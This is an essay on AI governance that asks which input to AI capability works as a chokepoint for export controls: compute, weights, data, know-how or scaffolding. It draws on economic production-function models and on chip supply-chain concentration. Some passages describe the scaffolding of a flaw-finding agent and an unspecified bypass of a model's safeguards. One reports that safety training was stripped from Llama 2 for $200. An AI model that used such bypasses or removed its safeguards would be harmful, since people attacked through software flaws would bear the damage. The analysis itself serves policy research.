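# Which Input to AI Capability Is a Real Chokepoint: Compute, Weights, Data, Know-How or Scaffolding

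## The inputs to an AI capability and the aims of controlling them

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as translating a contract, writing a program or finding a security flaw in someone else's software. It depends on several inputs. Developers need specialized chips and a great deal of data to train a model. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and someone then has to build ordinary software around that file and know how to use the result. Governments and some model developers try to limit who can get certain inputs. For example, the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and several leading developers keep their weights secret.

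A government that could control only one of these inputs would want it to be a chokepoint. An input is a chokepoint if its shortage currently limits what the target can do, the target cannot replace it in time, and somebody controls nearly all of its supply. Whether chips or weights are chokepoints depends partly on how well the other inputs can substitute for them, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. It also depends on whether people can copy the input and what the government wants the control to achieve.

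### From chips to a working agent

An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps instead of answering a single question. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, describes an agent that searches for flaws in software. The agent found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. An attacker could have used the bug to crash machines over the internet.

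Building such an agent starts with data, the text, code and images from which a model learns. Developers gather most of it from across the internet, then clean it, remove duplicates and filter it, which takes a lot of human labor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that they also make growing use of synthetic data, which software generates to imitate real data. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to break into computers. Carlini and colleagues say the skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. That suggests that, at least in this case, there was no separate set of hacking data to restrict.

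Compute is the processing power of AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs). In the main stage of training, tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips work for weeks or months while the model processes billions or trillions of examples. When the model makes a mistake, the training program adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. A second stage, which needs less compute and more human work, refines the model by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding good outputs. Whoever holds the file of weights can run and modify the model. Some developers let anyone download this file, and their models are called open-weight, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access to the model.

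On its own, a model only turns inputs into outputs. The software that makes it a working agent is the scaffolding, which *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for flaw-finding agents, describes as managing the agent's tools, context and permissions. Carlini and colleagues call their scaffolding simple. It starts a sealed-off computing environment containing the target program and its source code, opens Anthropic's coding tool there, and gives the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It repeats this until it gives up or writes a report with a working demonstration. Before running many copies in parallel, the researchers have the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. They then assign each copy a different file, starting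 with the highest rated. A final agent reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and worth attention.

Know-how is the skill and undocumented knowledge of the people who build, train or use AI systems. Anthropic still hired security professionals to check the agent's reports by hand before sending them to the people who maintain the software. Users may need less skill than before. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening for a way to run code on someone else's machine, and found a complete attack program the next morning, though they were still engineers at the company that made the model. Criminals seem to have had a harder time. When the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, one person interviewed for Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that the skill needed to use AI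 for attacks at scale "has not caught up with the desire to do so."

Know-how and scaffolding overlap, because a good scaffold is largely know-how written down as code. Writing it down changes how easily it spreads.

### Training, inference and experiments

Developers use compute for training, inference and experiments, and a control may affect one of these uses without affecting the others. Training produces the model's weights, and inference runs the finished model. Experiments are everything a developer tries before committing to a large training run.

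Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running a single copy of it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running one copy takes a single cluster of a few GPUs. The search that found the OpenBSD bug took about a thousand agent runs and cost under $20,000, or less than $20 a run on average. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Across the industry, inference still uses a great deal of compute because companies serve millions of customers. More inference compute also improves capability directly, since newer "reasoning" models give better answers when they have more computing power to work through intermediate steps.

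Experiments get less attention than they should. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the work that precedes a named model's final training run: trials at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas, and whole models that the company never releases. Press reports collected by the research group Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The training figure includes a good deal besides final runs, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the company's research and development compute that year went to research and experiments. A law that caps the size of a single training run therefore leaves much of a developer's research unrestricted, while an embargo on chips restricts training, inference and research together.

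### Which inputs people can copy

While one company is using a chip's processing power, another cannot, and whoever physically holds the chip can switch it off. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone who has them can copy at almost no cost. Once a file is on the internet, taking down the original does not remove the copies.

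Weights are hard to control. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also creates many copies, because developers run many instances of a model on different chips and save checkpoints as they go. Even a developer who deleted every copy could not prove it to a foreign government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A smuggler who gets a thousand chips past customs must smuggle again to get more, whereas a thief who copies the weights once can share them with any number of people.

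A provider can partly avoid this problem by selling access to a model without releasing its weights. It can then cut off a customer much as the owner of a data center can. But the customer keeps the model's outputs and can train another model on them, a practice called distillation.

Know-how fits neither group. It spreads when people move or teach others, and both take time. Barnett notes that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government that recruited them for a secret program might have trouble hiding it. But officials cannot count talent as they can chips, and in a free country they have limited power to tell people where to work.

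The older way of dividing up the subject is the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and computing power, named by Buchanan (2020) in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. In Buchanan's summary, machine learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad mostly covers the making of a model. It has no separate place for the finished weights, the scaffolding or the person using the model, which matter most to somebody who only wants to use a model. Sastry and colleagues add people to the scheme, mainly as the ones who make the other three work. Algorithms do not need an entry alongside compute, weights, data, know-how and scaffolding, because a published method is available to everyone and an unpublished one is part of its owner's know-how. Better methods, or algorithmic progress, reduce the compute developers need to reach the same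 capability.

### Three aims of control

Rival denial means keeping a competitor behind the frontier. The standard example is the US rules of October 7, 2022, which banned the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organizations and restricted the equipment for making them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the purpose of such controls as slowing Chinese AI and giving American developers more time. Washington has since loosened the rules for some chips. Rival denial succeeds as long as the competitor stays behind, even if it becomes very capable.

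Threshold denial means keeping a fixed dangerous capability out of many hands, however far the frontier advances. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. The government did not publish the order, as the law and policy journal Just Security pointed out, so its aim has to be inferred from the company's statements. According to Anthropic's account, as summarized by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities.

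General restraint means slowing everyone's AI progress, including that of allies. No government has imposed it, but Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what it would take. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track every new chip, restrict research that would make the limit useless, and inspect one another for compliance.

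An input can be decisive for one of these aims and nearly irrelevant for another. Published weights are an example. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested by June 2026, trailed the closed frontier on hacking tasks by 4 to 7 months. A government seeking rival denial might accept that, since a competitor who downloads such a model is still months behind. For threshold denial, the lag only delays failure. On AISI's narrower tasks, anyone with suitable hardware could do in June what Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 could do in February.

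It matters a lot where a government sets the threshold. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Given a set of flaws in Firefox, it produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181. A government that set the threshold at finding flaws had therefore failed by June, while one that set it at writing attacks unaided may have had a little longer, though probably not much. In August, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking...* (Axios, 2026) reported that Z.ai had judged its next model, GLM-5.3, so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

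The pattern for chips is nearly the opposite. A rival state that wants to build its own frontier models needs tens of thousands of chips, and more for each new generation, so an embargo hinders it year after year. A criminal gang that downloads somebody else's weights needs only a few chips, or a few thousand dollars to rent some, so the embargo barely affects it. Compute is central to general restraint, but Barnett thinks controlling it stays workable only while no catastrophically dangerous model exists. After that, inspectors would have to watch even very small clusters, because those could run such a model. A shortage of know-how probably hinders mostly amateurs, since national intelligence services already employ skilled hackers.

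Governments do not always say which aim they have. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that the United States never settled which harm its AI controls should prevent, and that limiting compute, at first a convenient proxy for reducing danger, became the objective. Gupta and Reddie's clearest case is President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Its stated worries were weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which implies an aim of threshold denial, but its reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A small, specialized system trained with far less compute can still do military harm. Gupta and Reddie point to models that Ukraine's military runs on modest hardware, which are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models.

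People who have thought about which input to control tend to land on one of five answers:

- Control the chips. Sastry and colleagues favor compute because governments can detect it, count it and withhold it, and because few companies can make it.
- Guard the weights, since whoever gets the file gets the result of the whole training effort for the price of copying it.
- Look to know-how and scaffolding. Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE runs a flaw-finding system of its own, argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat is the system, not the model."
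- Protect data, and above all the outputs of leading models, from which a competitor can distill its own.
- Expect no single input to hold for long. Chatham House takes this view and recommends several layers of control at once, on the grounds that somebody will eventually get around any one of them.

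## How to tell whether an input binds

All five answers rest on a guess about what happens to a capability when one input grows or shrinks and the others stay the same. Economists usually answer the same question about factories and farms with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Treating an AI capability as a quantity is reasonable for the number of software flaws a team finds in a month, but less so for a skill that a model either has or lacks. Using the formula also requires a numerical estimate of how easily the target could manage without the input, and the conclusion depends heavily on that estimate.

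### Substitutes and complements

The standard choice is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For two inputs X and Y it is

output = (aX<sup>ρ</sup> + bY<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a and b set how much each input matters, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When X becomes 1% more expensive relative to Y, a cost-minimizing buyer reduces the ratio of X to Y by about σ percent.

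The formula raises each input to the power ρ, adds the results and then undoes the power. Most of its behavior depends on the sign of ρ. If σ is 2, ρ is one half, and a producer with no X still gets some output from Y. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so a very small X makes X<sup>ρ</sup> very large, and undoing the power turns that into a very small output, however much Y there is. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where ρ is zero, but if a and b add up to 1, it approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, X<sup>a</sup>Y<sup>b</sup>, as σ approaches 1.

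As σ falls towards 0, output approaches the smaller of X and Y, which is the case of fixed proportions. A workshop with 100 bicycle frames and 60 pairs of wheels can make 60 bicycles, and another 100 frames would not help.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else unchanged. In the CES function, the marginal product of X is a(output/X)<sup>1/σ</sup>. When σ is 0.2, the exponent is 5, so doubling the amount of X per unit of output cuts the marginal product by a factor of 32. When σ is 2, the same doubling cuts it by less than a third.

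A shadow price is what one more unit of an input would be worth to a producer who has reached a limit. A firm that can buy as much as it likes keeps buying until the last unit earns just what it costs, so the shadow price equals the market price. An extra dollar then brings the same return whichever input the firm spends it on, and no input binds more than the others. A control such as an embargo can make an input bind by forcing the firm to stop buying early, which raises the shadow price above the official price. The difference is roughly the premium a smuggler could charge.

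An input's output share, s, is its marginal product times its quantity, divided by total output. If s is 0.4, then 1% more of the input adds about 0.4% to output. In a competitive market, s is also the fraction of revenue that firms spend on the input, which makes it fairly easy to measure. But s only predicts the effect of small changes, and for large ones the elasticity of substitution, σ, matters more.

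### An unlimited input and a missing one

If we choose units so that X, Y and output all equal 1 today, then a is s and b is 1 − s. With Y fixed at 1, output is (sX<sup>ρ</sup> + 1 − s)<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks to zero as X grows without limit, and only the second term remains. Output approaches a ceiling of (1 − s)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, or (1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

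If somebody instead cuts X to a fraction k of today's amount, output becomes (s·k<sup>ρ</sup> + 1 − s)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, or k<sup>s</sup> when σ is 1.

For an input with an output share of 0.4, the two formulas give these results:

| σ | Output if the input becomes unlimited | Output if the input falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.22 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.40 |
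| 2 | no limit | 0.53 |

When σ is low, an unlimited supply of one input adds little to output, but losing access to it cuts output sharply. At σ = 0.2, doubling X raises output from 1 to only 1.12, and an infinite supply adds almost nothing more, while losing nine-tenths of X destroys 87% of output. When σ is high, losing an input does much less damage. At σ = 2, even a complete cutoff leaves output at 0.36.

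The same σ produces both columns. Someone who thinks free model weights change little because most people lack the other inputs is assuming a low σ, so they should also expect that a team with the other inputs but no weights is losing a great deal.

The cut also changes the share s. In the σ = 0.2 row, X's share rises from 0.4 to almost 1, and practically nothing except more X would help. At σ = 2, its share falls to 0.17 because the producer has largely switched to Y.

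Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the formula for an unlimited input to ask what AI could do for the whole economy. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If AI supplied unlimited software and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. They estimate that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, makes up a third of GDP. An unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by just under a fifth at the same σ of 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the rest of the economy would limit the gains, partly because AI does not create land or natural resources and organizations take time to change. The result depends heavily on σ. At 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would more than triple GDP.

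Jones and Tonetti do not calculate the opposite case, but their numbers can be put into the second formula. With a share of 2% and σ = 0.3, losing nine-tenths of all software would cut GDP in half. That is probably too pessimistic after the first few weeks, because people would go back to doing some of the work by hand. But losing an input that costs very little can evidently do a lot of damage, so an input's cost is a poor guide to whether withholding it would work.

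The reservation about the first few weeks applies generally. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output requires many complementary tasks, but a machine can completely replace a person within any one task. Firms reassign tasks as machines and wages change, so once they have had time to adjust, capital and labor replace each other more easily than σ alone implies. A target that faces an embargo adapts in much the same way. Its σ might be close to 0 in the first month and well above that five years later.

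Most estimates of σ for capital and labor are below 1, and Jones and Tonetti cite values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because the estimates include some of the reassignment of tasks. They also note that the share of US business income going to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing power easily replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their money on it as it got cheaper. This is good evidence about the economy as a whole but weak evidence about AI research, for which economists have only started to estimate σ.

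Not everyone accepts that weak links will hold AI back for long. In the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI companies to this disagreement about bottlenecks. The disagreement also matters for controls. If AI quickly takes over the remaining human tasks, a shortage of skilled people stops binding early, because skilled people are the input AI replaces most directly.

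### Chains of steps

The phrase "weak link" is also used in discussions of a different model, and people often confuse the two. Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a firm makes its product by completing n tasks. Each worker has a quality q, the average fraction of the product's full value that survives that worker's task. A q of 0.95 might mean a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining the product. Expected output is proportional to all the workers' qualities multiplied together.

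If ten steps each have a quality of 0.9, the product keeps 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 0.35, of its potential value. Perfecting one step raises that to 0.39, a gain of one-ninth, whichever step the firm perfects. If output instead equaled the quality of the worst step, perfecting one step would leave it at 0.9.

Marginal Revolution's *Does the O-Ring model hold for AIs?* describes Kremer's model as one where a process is "no better than its weakest link." AIs with an IQ of 160 working alongside people with an IQ of 120 would then produce roughly what an all-120 team would. In Kremer's formula, however, the smarter AIs would still raise output, because qualities multiply and so have an elasticity of substitution of 1. Since no quality can exceed 1, improving a step that is already at 0.9 can raise output by at most one-ninth, while bringing a step from 0.5 to 1 doubles it. The worst step is therefore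 still the best place to look for improvements.

In Kremer's model, an improvement to one step is also worth more when the other steps are good. Perfecting one step out of ten adds 0.04 if the other nine are at 0.9, and 0.10 if they are perfect. Kremer uses this to explain why the best workers end up in the same firms. For AI, it implies that a better model helps an expert team more than a weak one, at least when success depends on getting a long series of steps right.

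Quantity can often replace quality for AI agents, contrary to Kremer's assumption that, for example, two mediocre chefs do not add up to one good chef. If a ten-step job succeeds 35% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one success about 99% of the time, provided that failures are independent and have little consequence, and that somebody can recognize a success. The search that found the OpenBSD bug worked this way, using about a thousand runs. More inference compute can then make up for a weaker model, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step or the first failure alerts the victim.

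Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since damaging a single link can do great damage overall. An economy needs improvements in nearly all of its links before it grows much faster, but an attacker only has to break one, for example by using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. So although unlimited software would add only a percent or two to GDP, the same software could still cause serious harm if misused.

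But the attacker's project is a chain too. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic has to obtain a pathogen, grow it and release it, and a failure at any step ends the attempt. How much a newly available model helps depends on what else that person has. Somebody who lacked only the expertise the model supplies would move from 0.13 to 1 in the table above, an eightfold gain, while somebody who also lacked a laboratory and practical skill would gain almost nothing. The same model can be the binding input for one group and irrelevant to another, so claims about the bottleneck for misuse are hard to assess unless they name the group.

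### From a binding input to a chokepoint

An input can bind even when no government can withhold it from a rival. A shortage of electricity may well limit how many data centers a country can build, but no foreign government can switch off the electricity supply of the United States or China.

Even where a government can refuse to sell an input, the effect depends heavily on how much of the supply it controls. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country that threatens to withhold goods or services unless others do as it asks. The paper measures the dominant country's power over another country by the profits that firms there would lose without those supplies, after rearranging their purchases as well as they can. The dominant country can demand concessions up to that amount. The same amount measures the damage from denial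 if it carries out the threat.

In their model, withholding a share ω of a country's imports of some input raises the price of the remaining imports, taken as a bundle, by a factor of (1/(1 − ω))<sup>1/(ε − 1)</sup>. The ε here is the elasticity between different foreign suppliers' versions of the same input. It is separate from σ, which describes how well other inputs replace that input altogether. For chips, ε would describe how easily a buyer can switch from American to Chinese chips, and σ how easily a buyer can do with fewer chips by using better methods or more people. Clayton and colleagues use an ε of 1.78 for financial services, where alternatives are poor, and 6 for goods. Their formula then gives these price increases:

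| Share of imports withheld | Financial services (ε = 1.78) | Goods (ε = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 85% | 11 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 47 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | about 370 times | 2.5 times |

Going from 85% to 95% control multiplies the price of financial services by another factor of four. The loss to the whole country is much smaller than these price increases imply, because firms can turn to domestic suppliers and finance is only a small part of what they buy. But that loss also rises steeply near full control. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies supply more than 80 or 90% of many countries' imported financial services. They conclude that the coalition would lose an enormous amount of power if its share fell from 90% to 80%, because a small or medium-sized economy can resist much of the pressure if a rival supplies a tenth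 of the market.

A supplier with 10% of the world's advanced chips could keep a small country going, but not a country that wants a third of them. The result is also a reason not to use a chokepoint too often, because each use encourages customers to build up the alternative supplier. Russia, for example, tried to reduce its dependence on Western finance after its 2014 invasion of Crimea.

A single government rarely controls 95% of anything, so most controls need a coalition. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied shared goods for which the total equals the smallest individual contribution, so any member can hold the total down. The example is a low-lying island where each family maintains the sea wall on its own land, and the water comes in at the lowest stretch. An export ban is similar if the buyer can simply order from the most permissive member. If five countries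 ban the sale of a machine and a sixth keeps selling it, the buyer can still get the machine.

This applies fully to model weights, since one company that publishes a file can supply the whole world. Downloaders all have access to the best model that anyone has published, so from their side the situation resembles Hirshleifer's other rule, "best-shot", in which the total is the largest individual contribution. With chips and machines, the permissive member can sell only what it makes or can obtain, so its market share and how fast it can expand both matter.

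The answer can vary from product to product, even within one firm. Mertens, in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability*, observes that one of a company's products may be a potent chokepoint while customers easily replace its others, and suggests four sources of chokepoints:

- networks that become more useful as more countries join them;
- a technological lead;
- raw materials found in only a few places;
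- a dominant buyer, on whom the sellers depend.

Jones uses the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines as an example of a weak link. They belong under technological lead.

So an input is a chokepoint for a particular target if it meets these conditions:

1. The target cannot easily replace it, either with another input or with another version of the same one.
2. It is scarce for the target, or becomes scarce once the supplier stops selling.
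3. Somebody can actually withhold it. They have to be able to identify the buyers and refuse them, and the target must not already hold a copy it can reproduce or a stockpile that will last.
4. The people withholding it cover almost all of the supply, including resellers and the least strict member of any coalition.
5. All of this stays true for long enough to serve the aim.

An input has to meet all of them. A ban that covers every supplier achieves little if the target can switch to a substitute within a year, and an irreplaceable input is not a chokepoint if one supplier gives it away.

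How long and how severe a shortage must be depends on the aim. For rival denial, cutting a competitor's output to a fifth of what it would have been is a success whatever the absolute level. For threshold denial, the same cut may fail. It would stop a group that had only just enough resources for some dangerous capability, but a country that started with a hundred times the resources needed would still have twenty times the requirement.

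### Signs that an input binds

Governments can seldom measure σ for the target they have in mind, so they need cruder evidence. Development economists have had the same trouble with poor countries, which tend to lack many things at once. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed looking for the few constraints that hold back growth most instead of fixing everything. Their decision tree starts from low investment, separates poor returns from expensive finance as possible causes, and then divides each into narrower causes. Not all constraints bind equally, as Rodrik explains in *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, and the most binding is the one whose removal would raise growth most.

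*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008), a later guide, explains how to make such a diagnosis persuasive using four signs.

A binding input has a high shadow price. For example, if a country is short of educated workers, they should earn far more than uneducated ones. The official price of a controlled input can mislead, because sellers may not be allowed to sell it at any price. Smugglers' prices, or the rent the target pays to use the input abroad, are more informative. AI chips are expensive everywhere, so a high price has to be compared with a benchmark, such as the price in a country without the control.

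The most direct evidence that an input binds is that output changes when its supply changes. But companies with the best prospects attract the most money and buy the most chips, so chips and results would be correlated even if chips did not bind. A sudden change from outside, such as a new export rule, is therefore better evidence than a comparison between rich and poor companies.

One sign that an input binds is that people go to trouble and expense to get round the constraint. Firms buy diesel generators where the power grid is unreliable. For AI, the equivalents would be smuggling, renting computers abroad, or hiring away a competitor's staff. But if the evasion succeeds and gets cheaper with practice, the input fails the replacement and coverage conditions for a chokepoint.

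When an input is scarce, those who need it least do best. The guide gives the example of the Sahara, which has plenty of camels and hardly any hippopotamuses, so one could infer that water is scarce there without measuring the rainfall. If the successful AI developers in some country were the ones whose methods used unusually little compute, that would suggest that compute is scarce there. But a restriction that lasts long enough to produce such methods would also weaken over time, because other developers can copy the methods, which raises σ for those developers too.

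All four signs concern constraints that already bind. That is enough for growth diagnostics, which helps countries decide which shortage to relieve, but a government that wants to deny an input has to predict a shortage that does not exist yet. Before an embargo, the input may be cheap and plentiful, with nobody trying to get round a shortage, so all four signs are negative. In the calculation above, software accounted for only 2% of GDP, yet cutting its supply halved output. A low price is therefore weak evidence that withholding an input would fail. Judging that requires an estimate of σ over the right period, or a case in which somebody actually cut off the supply.

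## The case for compute

Compute comes closer than any other input to meeting all the conditions for a chokepoint, and governments have done more to withhold it than anything else in AI. The standard argument, set out by Sastry and colleagues in 2024, is that compute is necessary for building a frontier model, that governments can detect, deny and count it, and that very few companies can make the chips. The argument gets much weaker if any of these claims is wrong, and some have better evidence than others.

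### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

The evidence that compute is necessary is mostly historical. Since about 2010, the amount used to train the largest models has doubled roughly every six months. Companies kept paying for it because scaling laws, which are statistical regularities, let them predict how much a larger training run would reduce a model's errors. The first groups to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had plenty of compute or had received large grants from groups that did. But developers usually increased compute, data and model size together, so while the record is good evidence that adding compute works, it is weaker evidence about how well a developer with little compute could do by other means.

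Large amounts of compute are fairly easy to detect because the machines take up a lot of space and use a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, AI chips from the American company Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the world exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellites can spot most buildings of that size, though a determined government could put one underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images don't show what the chips are doing, however, and most large data centers mainly do ordinary computing.

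Compute is simple to deny in principle, since whoever holds the chips can switch them off, and cloud companies routinely close customers' accounts. It is also simple to count, since the number of chips multiplied by their published speed gives an upper limit on what a developer can train in a given time. Sastry and colleagues rate a finished model, by contrast, as hard to detect and to count.

### From lithography machines to data centers

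The claim about supply is the easiest to check. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in each layer of the industry and found that it rises steeply from the companies that sell AI models to those that supply machines and materials. The shares below are Akimitsu's, except for the fabrication estimate, which comes from Epoch AI. Epoch AI also tracks who owns the finished chips.

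| Step | Main suppliers and their share | Government best placed to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML, 100% | Netherlands |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% together | South Korea and the United States |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, about 86% | United States |
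| Data centers | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% of AI compute | United States |

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. ASML spent decades and billions of dollars developing the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Some analysts think a chipmaker could produce high-end chips without EUV, but much less efficiently. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, buys EUV machines and does most of the advanced fabrication. Its share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), so its position is not eroding yet.

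High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can move between them quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin silicon wiring layer. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging was the main bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025. Over 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processors. Making more processors alone would have produced few extra AI chips that year. Chinese companies may face a different bottleneck from Nvidia's, because an embargo changes which parts are scarce.

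Nvidia dominates chip design, but its dominance is slightly overstated. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's holdings at about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that is on chips Google designed itself. Those chips therefore make up nearly a fifth of the total, and Nvidia's market-share figures probably mostly leave them out. This hardly matters for an American export control, since both companies are American.

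A chip needs every one of these steps, so a coalition can stop a rival from making chips if every supplier of any one step refuses to sell to the rival. For EUV machines, only ASML has to refuse, while for memory, two South Korean companies and an American one would have to. That makes lithography the most attractive place to act against a rival's own production. A ban on machines doesn't stop the rival from buying, smuggling or renting finished chips, so the American rules cover chips as well.

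Washington does not control the lithography step, however, where the Dutch company ASML has the most complete monopoly in the chain. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays Bloomberg and Reuters reports about a bill in Congress that would make allies tighten their controls on China or face American restrictions on their equipment. The bill would cover the sale and servicing of some of ASML's older machines. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the government opposes the bill's reach and was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. The Dutch object to American authority over a Dutch company, and the existing curbs on ASML's advanced machines remain.

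An EUV machine may also have reached China. Chen (2026), in *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China*, relayed a Bloomberg report that American officials had confronted ASML with this concern. Nobody has shown that it happened, and Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, says the rumor has been ridiculed. One machine would not supply an industry, though engineers might learn something by taking it apart.

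China has its own chokepoint further up the supply chain. According to Akimitsu, it produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, which some chips need in tiny amounts, and it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

### Training a model and running one

Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second and achieves about 30% of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy about 43,000 chips for three months, which is within Barnett's range of 10,000 to 100,000. A single copy of the finished model processes only one user's text, so it needs little more than the chips required to hold the weights and answer at a tolerable speed. Sastry and colleagues put that at perhaps a few dozen chips in 2024, and Barnett now puts it at a few.

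Compute still limits how widely somebody can use a model. If each copy needs ten chips, the cluster that trained the model could run more than 4,000 copies at once, which a small group could not match. But some harms take little compute. A small group could afford the whole search that found the OpenBSD flaw.

Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why regulating the use of models is not enough, both of which follow from this gap. Regulators cannot find every computer that runs a model, particularly after someone has published or stolen the weights. A small amount of computing can also do disproportionate damage, because a computer virus designed on a few chips can spread around the world. Safeguards inside the model do not help much once outsiders have the weights. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with one GPU and $200. Regulators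 who want to use compute as a control therefore have to act before the model exists.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a training run triggers legal duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and required developers to notify the government before a larger run and share their safety test results. It set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained on biological sequence data, because officials worried about biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

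The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

Both rules use compute to decide which developers to look at, not to forbid training runs, and a rough measure may be good enough for that. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, runs ten times larger will be normal in about 20 months. Better algorithms also let smaller runs produce the same capability.

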